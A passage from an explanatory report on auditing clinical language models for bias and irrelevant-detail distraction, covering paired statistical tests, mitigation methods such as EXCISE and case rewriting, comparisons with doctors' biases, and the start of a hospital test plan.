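A split at least as uneven as the lopsided result would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, which is good evidence that the second version of the patient gets less care on average. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.0055, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the simple formula or a slightly adjusted exact test because the exact test is too cautious. The same simple formula gives a score of about 65 for the chest pain result in the triage audit described earlier, which had 91 flips against women and 10 against men.

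Only repeated runs of both versions can identify which of the 34 patients lost care because of the changed detail, since noise would have flipped many of those answers anyway. The figures hint at how the effect is spread across cases. If every case had shifted by five points, the squared term would add only 0.05² × 400 = 1 flip, not 12. A 60-point shift in about 33 cases fits better, since 33 × 0.6 gives the net loss of 20 and 33 × 0.6² gives the 12 extra flips. The tester should look for a type of case that the model handles very differently when the detail changes.

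The even result has the same flip rate but shows no sign of a directional effect. The model is still unreliable, because one recommendation in eight changed for no good reason. The result also doesn't prove that the model treats the two groups alike.

### Pairing on the seed

Testers can sometimes remove part of the noise by using the same seed for both patients. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of draws. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability 60% for one patient and 62% for the other. With separate draws, the two answers differ 48% of the time. If both use the same draw from 0 to 100, they differ only when it falls between 60 and 62, which happens 2% of the time.

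Sharing a seed usually helps less with real answers, because once the two texts differ by a word, the same random draws can select different tokens. Young and Matthews ran both versions of each pain case with the same seed and found that this typically reduced flips by only about a tenth. Half of the model set-ups that accepted a seed showed no reduction, including all those that reasoned at length. A seed also controls only the random choice of tokens. Removing the variation that comes from the server takes separate measures, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

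The flip rate between patients and the floor should both come from runs with the same seed, or both from runs with different seeds. When Ministral 3 14B saw explicit labels for race and sex, changing the patient but not the seed flipped 7.6% of its opioid decisions. The floor was 17.1%, but it was measured by rerunning the same patient with different seeds. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the model varies less between patients than it does on a single patient. When the seeds also differed between patients, the flip rate was 18.8%, which is the figure to compare with the floor.

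However the tester sets the seeds, they should run both versions over the same period, in random order. If one version runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, an overnight change in the model, like the one in Gemini 3.8 Flash, could be mistaken for bias.

### Counting cases and comparisons

The worked example assumes 400 different cases. If the tester had run 40 cases ten times each, there would still be 400 pairs, but the p-value of 0.004 would be unreliable. Ten runs of one case share its peculiarities, so a single odd case could produce ten flips in the same direction. Averaging the runs within each case and then analysing the averages corrects this by making the sample size 40.

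The number of cases in a test limits how small the p-value can be, however many times the model answers each one. Young and Matthews's first set had six cases. If the changed detail makes no difference, each case is equally likely to lean either way, so there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. All six cases lean the same way in only two of them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 64 = 0.031. That is too large to remain significant after correcting for testing seven groups of patients.

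Without a correction, an audit that makes many comparisons will probably produce some false alarms. Holm's method limits the chance of even one. It ranks the p-values and requires the smallest of seven to be below 0.05 ÷ 7 = 0.0071, the next below 0.05 ÷ 6, and so on until one fails. The p-value of 0.004 would pass if it were the smallest of seven but not if it were the smallest of 20, where the limit is 0.0025. For very large audits, testers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they report.

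Even p-values can be noisy when they are estimated by simulation. Young and Matthews saw one corrected p-value move from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses of the same data, and they then raised the number of simulations from 10,000 to 200,000.

### When a test finds nothing

A statistically non-significant result may mean that there is no difference worth worrying about, or that the test was too small to find one. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reporting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

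The minimum detectable difference helps show which explanation is more likely. It is the smallest true difference that a test would detect in 80% of attempts, and it equals 2.80 times the standard error (1.96 for the usual significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). In the even result, the standard error of the net shift is √48 ÷ 400, or 1.73 percentage points, so the minimum detectable difference is 4.9 points. The test would probably have missed a true gap of three points. Halving the minimum detectable difference takes about four times as many cases.

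This figure describes the test's sensitivity and can't establish that two groups get the same care. Of the methods described here, only an equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, in which the tester first fixes a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. They do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

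For the even result, the 90% interval runs from 2.8 points less care to 2.8 points more. The tester can therefore claim equivalence if the margin is three points, but the result is inconclusive if the margin is two. McNemar's p-value is 1 in both cases.

The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which statistics can't supply. A difference of three percentage points may be tolerable for a routine follow-up call, but for emergency admission it means 30 more or fewer patients admitted in every thousand. For pain, researchers can base the margin on what patients say they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 mm on a 100 mm scale as the smallest important difference for people with lower back pain. Young and Matthews used a margin of one point out of ten for pain ratings, half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. They acknowledge that this is generous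 for a test of bias and also report results for tighter margins. The choice of margin mattered more for opioids. Of 238 differences in how often a model offered one, 229 were equivalent to zero within ten percentage points, but only 170 within five.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Suppose the 24 and 24 flips in the even result break down like this (again with invented figures):

| Type of case | Towards less care | Towards more care | McNemar's statistic |
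|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 18 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Mental health | 6 | 20 | 7.5 |
| All cases | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The model gives the second patient less care for chest pain and more intervention for mental health problems. Both effects are strong, but they cancel out in the total. An equivalence test on the total would miss them and falsely reassure a patient with chest pain.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem. When all 300 cases shifted by ten percentage points in the same direction, McNemar's test detected the effect 94% of the time. When half the cases shifted up by ten points and half shifted down, it detected an effect 5% of the time. The average flip rate was almost the same in both simulations.

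Testers should therefore analyse different kinds of case separately. They need to choose the groups before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one whose results lean one way by chance. Each group also needs enough cases of its own. In the same simulations, the test detected the uniform ten-point shift only 44% of the time with 100 cases and 15% of the time with 50.

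### Whether the gap is justified

A directional gap shows that the model responds to the changed detail. It is evidence of bias only if the detail should not have changed the decision, which must be judged by the clinical rule of relevance because McNemar's test cannot show it. For example, if the 34 and 14 flips concern how soon to admit patients, and the two versions differ in age, less urgent care for the younger patient may be correct.

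FairMedAgent includes a list, written before the tests, of differences that might be defensible, each in one direction only. For example, if a patient speaks little English, an earlier follow-up appointment or an extra referral may be good care, but a later appointment or a missing referral still counts against the model. The list allows no exception for insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency. The entries are the researchers' own judgements, which clinicians have not yet confirmed.

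Both the size and the direction of a gap need justification. If a model recommends admitting homeless patients five percentage points more often, someone has to check whether discharge would be unsafe for those extra patients.

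## Making models ignore distractors

The most detailed evidence on how to stop distractors from changing a model's answer comes from studies of the internals of open-weight models. Hong and colleagues found where in a model a distractor takes effect, then built EXCISE, a method that looks for the distractor in each case and blocks its influence. EXCISE works far better than telling a model to ignore irrelevant details. But the tests cover only small models and multiple-choice questions, and the method sometimes blocks a sentence that matters.

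### Where a distractor takes effect

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, that represents the token and its context. To compute a token's hidden state, the model uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel.

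A distractor sentence can influence the answer only if later tokens attend to it. Hong and colleagues left the distractor in the prompt but set later tokens' attention to it to zero in every layer and head. Across four models, this raised average accuracy on MEDQA-TD, their set of distractors aimed at particular wrong options, from 40.8% to 64.4%. The same models averaged 64.8% on the clean questions, so blocking a known distractor removes almost all of its effect.

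Switching off a fixed set of "distraction" heads works much less well because it makes the models avoid whatever option the added sentence suggests, even when that option is correct. Blocking the sentence brings accuracy close to the clean score whichever option it suggests. Switching off the heads also lowers accuracy on clean questions by 6 to 10 points. A good defence has to find the distractor in each case, because no fixed part of the model handles only distractors.

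One way to find the distractor is to compare the model's hidden states. Hong and colleagues ran each sentence through the model alone, ran the rest of the case separately, and measured how similar the two sets of hidden states were. Among questions where a distractor had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the sentence least similar to the rest of the case 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the test. In questions without a distractor, the sentence that most influenced the answer was the least similar one only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

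The measurement supports only the conclusion that the models recognise the distractor as off topic, which is weaker than recognising it as irrelevant. A sentence about a parrot's feathers is off topic in a case of leukaemia, but an odd remark that is just as off topic can be the clue to a rare disease.

### How EXCISE works

EXCISE combines the two findings in four steps:

1. Let the model answer normally. It gives every option a score, and its lead *m* is the score of its first choice minus the score of its second.
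2. Block each sentence in turn and measure the lead again between the same two options. If the lead is *m*ᵢ with sentence *i* blocked, the sentence's influence is *a*ᵢ = *m* − *m*ᵢ. Select the sentence with the highest influence.
3. Check whether that sentence fits the case. If *c*ᵢ is the similarity between its hidden states and those of the rest of the case, its discordance is *d*ᵢ = −(*c*ᵢ − average similarity of the other sentences) ÷ (standard deviation of the other sentences' similarities).
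4. If the discordance exceeds a threshold, give the answer obtained with the sentence blocked. Otherwise keep the original answer.

(Before step 3, the method subtracts the component that nearly all sentences' hidden states share, because otherwise every sentence looks similar to every other.)

In the leukaemia case with the aunt's parrot, using invented scores, the model scores teardrop cells 2.0 higher than smudge cells. With the parrot sentence blocked, smudge cells lead by 1.5, so *m*ᵢ is −1.5 and the sentence's influence is 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. Blocking the blood count lowers the teardrop lead only to 1.4, an influence of 0.6, and none of the remaining sentences has more influence than that. The parrot sentence has a similarity of 0.05, while the others average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its discordance is therefore (0.35 − 0.05) ÷ 0.15 = 2.0. This is above the threshold of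 1 used for this model, so EXCISE selects smudge cells.

Both the check for fit and the influence score matter. Without the check for fit, the method blocks the most influential sentence in nearly every case. In a clean case that sentence is often a key finding, so accuracy on clean questions falls by 7.9 to 10.2 points. Without the influence score, the method does about as well as the full version when the distractor is the only irrelevant sentence. But when Hong and colleagues added a second, harmless remark, it usually blocked that remark instead of the distractor and scored 7.2 to 10.0 points lower than the full method.

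### What EXCISE gains and costs

| Model | MEDQA-TD | Clean MedQA | Second clean test | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% → 56.4% | 63.4% → 61.7% | 82.7% → 83.1% | 0.04 → 0.82 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.7% → 57.4% | 61.7% → 59.6% | 76.1% → 72.1% | 0.04 → 0.73 s |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 37.7% → 59.2% | 63.0% → 61.5% | 77.9% → 75.4% | 0.04 → 0.72 s |

EXCISE gained 16.7 to 22.8 points on MEDQA-TD and lost 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions without distractors. On the milder MedDistractQA, it gained 5.0 to 10.7 points. It corrected 71% to 81% of the MEDQA-TD answers that a distractor had made wrong, and 90% to 94% when the researchers told it which sentence to block.

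The second clean test is the professional medicine part of MMLU, a general exam collection. Llama's 4.0-point loss there is a net loss of only 11 answers out of 272, but EXCISE changed its answers at about the same rates as on MedQA. It damaged 6.8% of Llama's correct answers and repaired 4.6% of its wrong ones, compared with 6.4% and 4.7% on MedQA. At similar rates, a model that starts with more correct answers will have more of them damaged and fewer wrong ones repaired.

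This makes the method less promising for stronger models. If the MedQA rates held for a model that scores 96% on clean questions, EXCISE would lower its score by about 6 points, more than the 3.8 that proprietary models lost on average to MedDistractQA's nonliteral distractors. The drop would probably be smaller, because a strong model would have fewer close calls between answers. But a strong model also needs the defence less, since unrelated reports barely affected the frontier models in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*.

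EXCISE also needs the model's attention weights, hidden states and option scores, which companies don't expose for their commercial models. It leaves cases of fewer than three sentences unchanged. It can block only one sentence, and when each case contained three further irrelevant remarks, the gains shrank from 14.5–23.3 points to 5.5–12.5, depending on the model and type of distractor. A case of *n* sentences needs 3*n* + 1 passes through the model. The delay is trivial for an exam question but not for a hospital record of 500 sentences, which would need 1,501 passes, many of them over the entire text.

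### Instructions, steering and reasoning

Hong and colleagues tested several simpler defences on the same three models. The table shows the change from the model's plain answer, with the range across models.

| Method | Change on MEDQA-TD | Change on clean MedQA | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant details | −0.5 to −0.2 | +0.2 to +0.6 | 0.04 |
| Steering | +1.1 to +4.7 | +0.5 to +0.6 | 0.04 |
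| Rewriting the case first | +2.8 to +15.0 | −0.6 to +0.9 | 3.2–4.2 |
| EXCISE | +16.7 to +22.8 | −2.1 to −1.5 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +7.1 to +10.7 | +6.0 to +9.7 | 2.0–6.1 |
| Reasoning after listing irrelevant details | +5.3 to +6.4 | +1.7 to +5.3 | 10.1–20.3 |
| Reasoning with EXCISE | +20.5 to +27.8 | +4.4 to +8.0 | 2.9–7.3 |

Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions in the problem description" made practically no difference. Vishwanath and colleagues had already tried an explicit instruction on MedDistractQA and found no significant effect (p = 0.341). Such an instruction can help only if the model can pick out the irrelevant sentence when asked. Zhou and colleagues' warning about false claims helped more.

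Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states, calculated from the average difference between clean and distracted cases. It takes almost no extra compute but helps little, and it lowered scores on the second clean test by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

Step-by-step reasoning raises scores with distractors mainly because it raises all scores. Distractors lowered Llama's score by 21.1 points when it answered directly and by 20.0 points when it reasoned first. Asking the model to judge each sentence's relevance before reasoning lowered accuracy on MEDQA-TD by 0.7 to 5.5 points compared with reasoning alone. Formatting errors explain part of this failure, since Meerkat gave its judgements in the requested format only 37% of the time, but Llama used the format 99% of the time and did not improve either.

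Choosing a medically trained model is no substitute for a defence either, as the MedDistractQA results showed.

### Rewriting the case first

The rewriting method, System 2 Attention, has the model extract the useful part of the text and then answer from that extract. The results depend on whether the model leaves out the distractor. Qwen3-8B kept the distractor in 86% to 91% of its rewrites and gained 2.8 points, while Llama kept it in 16% to 37% and gained 15.0. Phi-4, a larger model with 14 billion parameters, kept it in 8% to 12%. Rewriting raised Phi-4's score from 50.7% to 66.8%, slightly above the 66.0% it reached with EXCISE, and did not lower its clean accuracy. EXCISE therefore beats rewriting on the three main models but not on the best model Hong and colleagues tried, and stronger models may well rewrite even better.

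Rewriting also helps with patients' own accounts, where irrelevant material runs through the whole story. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one full of money and work troubles and the other full of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the patient denies hallucinations in the clinical version, and the narrator of the patient's version says there are no phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models got the clinical version right, but given the patient's version, eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

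The table shows average accuracy for 11 open-weight models.

| Method | Clinician's voice | Patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
| Reasoning and instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Rewriting as a clinical case | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
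| Filling in a fixed form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

When the model reasons step by step, it is as accurate for patients who write in their own voice as it is with rewriting, and more accurate for everyone else. Singh and colleagues nevertheless recommend rewriting because it halves the accuracy gap between the clinician's voice and the patients'. The instruction and the fixed form narrow the gap by lowering accuracy for the clinician's voice, which helps nobody. The gap may not be entirely due to voice, since the patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy.

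A more serious problem with rewriting is that the model adds details typical of clinical cases. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically about eight years off. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose. The rewrites also lost about a sixth to a fifth of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 4% of those in the clinician's version. The fixed form lost more than a quarter, partly because it had no field for remedies or exposures. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest allowing only values that appear in the source, and still showing the clinician the patient's own words.

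### Training on distractors

A developer can instead train the model on cases that contain distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on general tasks such as answering questions from documents, solving mathematics problems and using software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward whenever its final answer is right. The third method adds another reward if the model copies or paraphrases the useful passage into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model checks this text against the known passage.

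The scores below are averages over 11 tests, with distractors written to resemble the question.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| Imitating worked answers | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the right answer | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the useful passage | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Imitation made both models much worse, apparently because they lost skills. The extra reward helped because a right answer doesn't show whether the model found the evidence or remembered the answer. But the larger model gained only 2.8 points. The paper's most striking result for Qwen3-4B is a 55% improvement when the distractors were random documents. This looks like an arithmetical error, since the 11 scores behind it give about 25%.

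None of the 11 tests is medical, so how well the method would work on clinical cases is uncertain. Someone also has to mark the useful passage in each training case to compute the reward. This is easy enough for an exam question, but in a real record the decisive evidence may be scattered over several notes or consist of something missing. A model trained to quote what helps could still learn to overlook a finding that nobody had marked.

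### Filtering records before the model reads them

A hospital can also remove irrelevant text before it reaches the model. For *MedPAIR* (2025), physician trainees labelled the sentences of exam-style questions by relevance, and the researchers then removed any sentence that a majority had not marked as highly relevant. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 73.0% overall, but only from 95.6% to 96.4% on one easier subset.

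The larger gain may overstate how well the method works. People who have worked out an answer tend to mark the sentences that support it, so a filter based on their labels can reveal part of the answer. Even so, a model could answer between 1.6% and 18.5% of the questions correctly only when given sentences that the trainees had rated as irrelevant or of low relevance, depending on the model and question set. If doctors in training discard evidence that a model needs, an automatic filter will sometimes do so too.

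In practice, filtering usually means choosing which whole notes to give the model. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes projects that used language models to extract facts from patient records for research. The first batch often included many irrelevant notes, which slowed the model and sometimes produced spurious results. Choosing the right notes took hours of discussion between clinical and technical staff, because the clinicians did not know how the database categorised them. Telling the model to read only the diagnosis section of a pathology report did not fully work. This kind of filtering is laborious, but a person can inspect the rule and see what it leaves out, which is much harder when the notes are rewritten.

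### Removing identity details

Deleting the patient's name, sex and race is the obvious remedy for bias. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender in their triage audit, DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women disappeared. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the two versions of each patient were then the same. The test can't show whether the model still treats real women and men differently because of other clues in their records.

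The deletion also reduced accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference triage level and 0 is chance agreement, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.598 to 0.584, GPT-4.1 Nano from 0.458 to 0.417, and Nemotron 3 Super from 0.436 to 0.208. Removing age may explain some of this, since age often affects how urgent a case is.

Deleting demographic details still leaves clues to a patient's identity. Purkayastha and colleagues cite work in which models recognised patients' race from medical images. An occupation, a pregnancy or a neighbourhood can also reveal who a patient is. The tests on patients' messages showed that models can treat patients they infer to be women differently even after gender markers are removed.

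Deleting details can remove information that a decision needs. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), another study of emergency triage, considers it reasonable to hide sex and race from a triage model but warns that other tasks depend on them, especially sex, because some illnesses produce different symptoms in women and men. Hiding sex can be harmful even in triage, because a system that doesn't know a patient's sex may leave a woman with an ectopic pregnancy waiting. Deletion is suitable when the formal rule of relevance gives the detail no role in the decision, such as a mention of a shelter in the record of a patient whose heart tracing is being read.

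### Prompts against bias

Telling a model not to discriminate has had mixed results. With a debiasing prompt, Gemini 3 Flash gave women the less urgent level 1.10 times as often as men, down from 1.34, and its accuracy did not fall. Its flip rate stayed at 11.7%, so the name and gender changed as many decisions as before, but the changes fell more evenly on women and men. This is fairer to the groups, but an individual patient's urgency level can still depend on a name. Outside medicine, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several such prompts and found none that worked consistently across models.

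Step-by-step reasoning has a somewhat better record. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, found smaller differences between demographic groups, on average, when models explained their reasoning about pain cases, though GPT-4's differences grew for chronic cancer pain. Part of the improvement arose because Gemma's chance of refusing pain relief fell below 0.2% with reasoning, which left almost no room for groups to differ. The models tested are now old, but *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* also found much less bias, and sometimes none, in reasoning models.

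Huang and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the effect of stigmatising language on models. For each of their four conditions, they had the most biased model either reason step by step or first rewrite the note in neutral terms. Neither method brought a substantial improvement, and rewriting did worse than reasoning. The researchers conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatising language and remain susceptible to it.

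Rewriting helps with a patient's metaphors but not with a doctor's contempt, plausibly because the contempt in these notes is often presented as fact. An editor can change "is insisting he has pain" to "reports pain", but can't tell from the note that a patient who "frequently" overuses oxycodone did so only "sometimes" in the original version. A careful editor would therefore keep the claim, and the bias would remain.

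Checking only the final decision can also make a remedy look better than it is. Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle, tolerance of pain or willingness to take medicines. The next clinician will read those assumptions even though the answers are the same.

### Training for equal treatment

Preference training is meant to make the model itself treat patients equally. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) describes one version. A teacher model answers a medical question that says nothing about the patient's identity, then adds demographic details without changing the question's meaning. The procedure ranks the answers given with and without those details. Training then adjusts a small set of added parameters so that the model favours the preferred kind of answer.

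The method depends on the choice of questions. Race should make no difference to pain relief, so it is sound to train a model to give the same answer when only the patient's race changes. If the model were also trained this way on questions where sex or ancestry matters, it would learn to ignore them there too. A developer therefore also needs to include pairs in which the answer should change.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that represent identity, hoping to edit them directly. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that the open-weight model OLMo-7B-Instruct stores a patient's gender in a narrow region, while race is spread more widely. An edit aimed at gender might therefore be fairly precise, while one aimed at race would be more likely to affect other things too. The finding comes from a single model, and even a precise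 edit would remove gender from cases where it is medically relevant.

### Stereotypes that fit the case

EXCISE may not avoid these difficulties, although this is an inference and not a test result. It blocks a sentence only if the sentence drives the answer and fits the case badly, and a stereotype fits well by definition. Models learn what goes together from text written by people, which often mentions drug-seeking alongside sickle cell pain, or anxiety alongside a woman's palpitations. A sentence of this kind would probably look consistent with the case, so EXCISE would not block it, however much it changed the answer.

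Two results bear on this indirectly. In MEDQA-TD, the check did worst on distractors about other people's illnesses, catching 81% to 86% of them. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a relative's medical history is closer to the case than a joke is. However, EXCISE improved accuracy on BiasMedQA's cultural cues by 5.9 points for Llama and 16.9 for Qwen, and the check marked 96% to 97% of those cues as out of place. But each cue is a separate sentence that openly backs a wrong answer. Real prejudicial wording tends to share a sentence with clinical facts, as in "a homeless man with crushing chest pain", and blocking that sentence would also remove the mention of pain.

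### Deleting a rare but decisive clue

The opposite error, blocking a relevant sentence, may be more dangerous. EXCISE blocks a sentence that strongly influences the answer and has little in common with the rest of the case, and a decisive clue to a rare disease can meet both conditions. Suppose a patient has a cough, fever and headache, and the last line of his history mentions that he has just bought a parrot. Parrots can carry psittacosis, an infection that causes pneumonia and needs a different antibiotic from the usual first choice. The parrot ought to change the answer, but a method that measures influence and fit could fail to distinguish it from the aunt's parrot in the leukaemia case.

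The exam results give some idea of how often this might happen. EXCISE blocked a sentence in 19% to 30% of the MedQA questions that had no added distractor. Most of these interventions left the answer unchanged, so accuracy fell by only about two points. But an average over exam questions is weak evidence about rare diseases, where one line of the history may be the only clue to the diagnosis.

Rewriting and filtering carry the same risk of losing relevant details. The fixed form that Singh and colleagues tested had no place for an exposure such as the parrot, and a filter that keeps only respiratory notes would exclude a vet's letter. Pairing each distractor with a similar sentence that should change the answer, as suggested earlier, would measure this risk, but none of the mitigation studies described here did this.

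A system can reduce the harm by keeping every sentence. EXCISE already computes the answer with and without the suspect sentence. When the two answers differ, the software could show the clinician both, along with the sentence responsible. The clinician could then check the detail, for example by asking who owns a parrot mentioned in the case.

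## Setting a pass mark for clinical use

No defence stops every distractor, and most reduce accuracy somewhat or add time, so a hospital has to decide how much failure it will accept. The obvious standard is the performance of the doctor who would otherwise make the decision. Irrelevant and prejudicial details mislead doctors too, and several experiments have measured how much.

### How far doctors are misled

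*Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014) describes an experiment in which 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Rotterdam each diagnosed 12 written cases. Some cases contained a finding that strongly suggests one disease but has nothing to do with the patient's problem. In complex cases, the residents were right 43% of the time without such a finding, 18% when it came at the beginning, and 36% when it came at the end. The researchers did not count the drop from 43% to 36% as an effect.

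These findings were harder to dismiss than the candy in a stranger's bag. In one case, a patient with stomach cancer smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. All three facts make an ulcer more likely, so they are relevant evidence under the formal rule. The residents who diagnosed an ulcer gave them too much weight.

A patient's manner can mislead doctors as well. In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?* (2017), Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues gave 63 family-medicine residents six vignettes in which the patient was either neutral or difficult. The residents diagnosed 64% of the neutral patients correctly and 54% of the difficult ones. They spent about as long on both, so haste doesn't explain the gap. Thinking the case through again raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, but it helped with neutral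 and difficult patients alike. A companion experiment with 74 internal-medicine residents, *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2017), made the same comparison.

Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, later gave ChatGPT the vignettes from these and two other experiments, running each vignette 50 times. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses without and with the misleading material.

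| Misleading material | Residents | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting finding at the beginning | 54% → 39% | 58% → 25% |
| Distracting finding at the end | 54% → 44% | 58% → 34% |
| Difficult patient, family medicine | 64% → 54% | 67% → 50% |
| Difficult patient, internal medicine | 51% → 41% | 63% → 50% |
| Similar case seen beforehand | 55% → 39% | 75% → 75% |

GPT-4 lost more accuracy than the residents when the misleading material was part of the case, but the differences were not statistically significant. The first four rows are based on only 26 vignettes, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. The last row shows that the residents, unlike GPT-4, wrongly carried an earlier diagnosis over to a patient who only looked similar.

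Written cases may understate the problem for doctors. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study in which 25 physicians watched filmed consultations. They were more likely to miss key facts when two complications were present, such as poor English and strong emotion.

### Doctors and the tone of a message

In 2025 Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reported that changing the style or tone of a message had no effect on clinicians' judgement. The fuller results in *Sense and Sensitivity* show some effect. Gourabathina and colleagues had ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, read the same rewritten messages as the models. In a like-for-like comparison from the paper's tables, colourful language lowered the physicians' accuracy by about five percentage points and GPT-4o's by about ten.

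Some of the physicians' drop in accuracy probably comes from the scoring. The answer key is the majority vote of the physicians who read the original versions, so they helped set the answers they were scored against, which gave them an advantage over those who read the rewritten versions. Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered the physicians' accuracy by about two points on every question, which may be roughly the size of the effect of the scoring.

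The study's headline comparison has the opposite fault, because it leaves out cases in which the physicians' majority verdict changed. These made up 9% to 27% of the cases with a changed tone, depending on the question and the rewrite. On the remaining cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, while most of the models lost several. Different physicians read each version, so some of the verdict changes were ordinary disagreement between doctors. The physicians seem to have been steadier than most of the models tested, but tone probably affected them too.

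### Why bias needs a stricter standard

Matching doctors is a defensible minimum for ignoring irrelevant details, because a patient whom the model doesn't assess will see a doctor, who can also be distracted. But doctors already treat some patients worse, so applying the same standard to bias could approve a model that does too.

*Gender disparity in analgesic treatment of emergency department patients* (2008) followed 981 adults with acute abdominal pain in one US emergency department in 2004 and 2005. Women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, and women waited a median of 65 minutes for it, compared with 49 minutes for men. Unlike vignettes, patient records can't hold everything else equal, but the gap in opioid treatment remained after the researchers adjusted for age, race, urgency and pain score. *A Multicenter Evaluation of the Impact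 of Sex* also found that women waited longer than men for pain relief when they had abdominal pain, but not when they had a fracture. Human bias therefore has no single value for a model to match. If a hospital used the first study as its standard, it would accept a system that gave painkillers to seven fewer women than men in every hundred.

An average can also hide bias among doctors. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, asked 222 white medical students and residents about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. About half thought at least one of 11 false statements was possibly, probably or definitely true. A quarter of the residents (seven of 28) thought Black people have thicker skin than white people.

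The trainees also assessed one Black and one white patient in mock cases. Those who held more of the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's on a scale of 0 to 10 and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who held fewer rated it about half a point higher. The two effects largely cancelled out, so there was no significant racial difference overall. A hospital that compared a model with this average would conclude that the trainees were fair, even though a Black patient's treatment could depend on which trainee was on duty.

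Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the experiment with two models of the time. GPT-4 rated 9% of the false statements as true and Gemini Pro 24%, compared with 12% for the trainees. GPT-4 roughly matched the trainees, but this does not count in its favour, because the statements are false.

There is a serious argument against holding a model to a stricter standard than doctors. If a hospital rejects a model with a two-point gap between women and men and keeps relying on doctors with a seven-point gap, women are worse off. But a hospital that uses this argument has to measure its own doctors' gap, and it would still have reason to reduce the model's.

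One model's error can also affect far more patients than one doctor's. Young and Matthews warn that a biased model could carry a disparity into every encounter, without the variation between clinicians that helps to expose one person's bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor wrongly sends home 1% of 4,000 patients a year, or 40 people. A model with the same error rate that advises a million people would give that wrong advice to 10,000. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another with different habits, but a second hospital may use the same model. But testers can run thousands of pairs on a model, and one correction can reach every hospital that uses it.

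### A test plan

Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort patients' online messages into those that need a reply today, those that can wait a week and those that need only advice on self-care. It could test the model in eight steps:

1. **Name the decision.** Write down what the model produces, who acts on it and which mistakes cause harm. The worst mistake here is to give an urgent message a lower priority.
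2. **List the details to ignore and the details to keep.** Spelling, jokes and the patient's race belong on the first list. Pregnancy and a new medicine belong on the second. Staff should finish both lists before anyone sees a result.
3. **Build pairs from local messages.** Remove anything that identifies the patient, then change one detail, using details that the hospital's own patients mention. Include borderline cases.
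4. **Add controls in which the detail should change the answer.** In a message about a bump on the head, "my sister takes a blood thinner" is a distractor, while "I take a blood thinner" makes the message more urgent.
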